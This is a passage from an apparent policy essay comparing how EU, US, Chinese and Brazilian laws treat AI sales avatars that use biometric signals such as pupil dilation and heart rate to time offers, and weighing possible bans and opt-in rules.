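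Much therefore depends on who counts as vulnerable. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the recognition that personal circumstances, and not only age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. But under the proposed test, the circumstance must be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that online vulnerability depends on the situation, and that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to pressure. A customer who is tired after a long day would probably not meet the proposed test, even if a headset could detect her tiredness and an avatar could use it to sell to her. The consumer organisation BEUC had asked for more in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), where it wanted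 the legal idea of the "average consumer" to reflect that everyone may be vulnerable online.

The proposal would also clarify that continuing to use a service can count as a commercial decision. This could help protect a customer when an avatar uses emotional pressure to keep her from leaving, even if she buys nothing. Fines could reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover in cases that the Commission handles itself. The proposal does not help the sofa customer now, because Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions and the rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force.

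### The United States

American federal law has no rule specifically for these avatars, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A false deadline is deceptive, but the FTC could act against a real one only if it were unfair, meaning that it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

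The FTC has long held that a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury. Its lawyers could therefore add up the losses of all 600 extra buyers, something the EU's ban on manipulation doesn't allow. The shop would reply that each buyer could have avoided the injury by turning down the offer. The FTC's best answer would be that people can't guard against the use of their pupil data if nobody has told them about it.

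In a 2023 policy statement on biometric information, the FTC warned that collecting such information secretly or unexpectedly may itself be unfair. Its definition covers data that describe a person's physical or behavioural traits, even if the data aren't used to identify them. The statement explains how the agency intends to apply existing law, and a company can't be fined for breaking the statement itself.

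Illinois has a stricter law with a much narrower scope. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a written release before a company collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint, a retina or iris scan, or a scan of hand or face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. A shop that negligently scanned the irises of 10,000 customers in Illinois could owe them $10 million. If it measured only their pupil size, it would probably owe nothing, because the law doesn't list that measurement. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case against Meta, that the law doesn't cover face measurements that can't identify anyone.

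Newer state laws protect more kinds of bodily data, but with limits. California treats neural data as sensitive. It defines them as information from measuring nervous system activity and excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. An EEG recording clearly qualifies, but an inference from a picture of the pupil probably doesn't. Colorado covers neural and other biological data only if a company uses or intends to use them for identification.

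Washington's My Health My Data Act may protect customers better. It counts bodily functions and vital signs as health data, which companies can collect only with consent or when they need it to provide what the person has asked for. Heart rate is a vital sign, so a company whose avatar used a shopper's watch to time its offers without her consent would risk violating the act. It is less clear whether a widened pupil reveals anything about her health. The act also lets consumers sue.

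Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose when an advert contains a "synthetic performer", a computer-generated figure that gives the impression of a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The law would cover a photorealistic saleswoman if a live sales conversation counts as an advert, which is unclear. It would not cover a cartoon animal or an avatar of a real celebrity, though other laws protect people's likenesses.

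Another New York law, which may matter more here, requires sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. The avatar's offer of 1,700 euros, or its equivalent in dollars, would seem to qualify. As in the EU, she would learn from the notice that the price was personalized, but not which of her data had influenced it.

### China and Brazil

China's rules deal more directly with computer-generated salespeople. Under regulations on livestream shopping that took effect in February 2026, sellers that use AI-generated hosts must label them and keep reminding viewers that they are artificial. The EU requires disclosure only by the first interaction, so a viewer who joins halfway through may miss it, and one who stays for an hour may forget it. However, a private conversation in a headset is probably not a livestream, so the Chinese regulations may not cover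 it.

The December 2025 draft of China's rules on humanlike AI came closer to addressing the sofa case. It barred providers from using algorithmic manipulation or "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions. It also expected providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, so they could step in when someone was in trouble. Such a rule would need strict limits on reusing those assessments, because a seller could also use signs of distress to decide when to make an offer.

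China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 forbids companies from using automated decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices. Companies that use such decisions for marketing must also offer either an option that isn't based on personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse. If a shop's avatar offers hesitant customers 200 euros off a sofa, people who decide quickly pay 200 euros more for the same sofa, and the shop would have to argue that the difference was reasonable.

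In 2021, a Brazilian court ruled against ViaQuatro, which had used cameras in the São Paulo metro to read passengers' faces for advertising. The company argued that its software did not identify passengers, but the court found that it had captured their images for commercial purposes without their consent and ordered it to pay 100,000 reais in damages. An appeals court raised this to 500,000 reais in 2023. The passengers' situation differs from that of a sofa customer who chooses to put on a headset and enter a shop, because they had to use the platforms to get to work. But the ruling shows that a company can lose such a case even if it did not try to identify anyone.

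### The gap between identity and preference

Many of these laws miss what Brittan Heller, a human rights lawyer, calls "biometric psychography" in *Watching Androids Dream of Electric Sheep* (2020). This is the use of bodily and behavioural data to measure how someone reacts to things over time, which can reveal her interests and her mental, physical and emotional state. Older biometric laws try to stop companies from identifying people. A seller usually knows who a customer is already, because she has logged in and entered her address, and wants to learn what she likes and when she is about to give in.

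The laws differ in how much of this gap they close:

| Law or policy | What makes a bodily signal count | Does the pupil reading in the sofa case count? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, special categories | It is used to identify someone, or reveals health, sexual orientation or another listed trait | Probably not, unless a court reads the ruling of 2022 broadly |
| AI Act, duty to inform | Software uses it to infer an emotion or intention | Probably |
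| FTC's 2023 statement | It describes a trait of an identifiable person's body | Yes |
| Illinois | It comes from a listed identifier, such as an iris scan | Probably not |
| California, neural data | It measures activity of the nervous system | Probably not |
| Washington, health data | It reveals something about health, including vital signs | Doubtful, though heart rate would count |

The legal gap is smaller than it was when Heller wrote, particularly in the EU. But the AI Act, which covers the inference most clearly, mostly requires the shop to tell the customer about it. The GDPR gives her stronger rights over her data, including the right to object, but she has to find out what happened and complain herself.

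Lawmakers could close more of the gap by extending strict consent rules to any measurement of a person's reactions. The rules would then protect readings of the customer's pupils without anyone having to prove that they revealed her health or identity. Unless the law made exceptions, the rules would also cover the eye tracking that lets a headset save computing work, and games such as HeartFortress that respond to a player's pulse. The customer would also face even more requests for consent.

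### What new bans would also stop

Rosenberg wants regulators to go further than requiring consent. In an article for the policy institute CEPA, he argues that they should at least ban AI systems from using people's real-time feedback, including their verbal and emotional reactions, to persuade them.

As worded, this ban would stop far more than the countdown. An AI seller that couldn't respond to what customers say would have to give everyone the same pitch, whether or not they had a dog, so customers would lose useful answers along with the pressure.

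A ban limited to bodily signals would be easier to defend, because there is little evidence that AI sellers need them. It would still stop an avatar from explaining the instalments again when a customer looks confused. It would also be hard to apply to models that process speech directly, because a seller might have to turn the speech into text first to remove the tone of voice.

Lawmakers could instead forbid particular responses to bodily signals, such as changing the price, setting a deadline or repeating an offer. The avatar could still respond by explaining the product, but not by rushing the customer. A seller might describe its pressure as an explanation, but an inspector could test for this by running the same conversation many times, with calm signals in half of the runs and hesitant ones in the rest. If deadlines appeared mostly with the hesitant signals, the inspector would have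 good evidence of a violation. The inspector would need access to the system that customers use, because a seller could supply a more compliant version for the inspection.

A minimum duration for offers would require no evidence about sensors. If every price quoted in a sales conversation had to stand for 24 hours, the customer could measure her door and think it over, whatever had prompted the avatar's offer. The rule would also stop honest flash sales, and it would need exceptions for products such as unsold hotel rooms and fresh food. It would not stop avatars from copying a customer's nods or giving slanted descriptions of rival products.

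Requiring sensing to be off until the customer turns it on would interfere least with what shops can offer. The Commission considered a similar default for addictive features but rejected it, partly because it might disrupt business models, according to Domínguez de Olazábal. Instead, companies must mostly provide an off switch. In the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal so tedious that people came to resent the rules. If sensing is off by default, shops have a reason to explain what customers would gain from it, and they may want a persuasive avatar to give that explanation.
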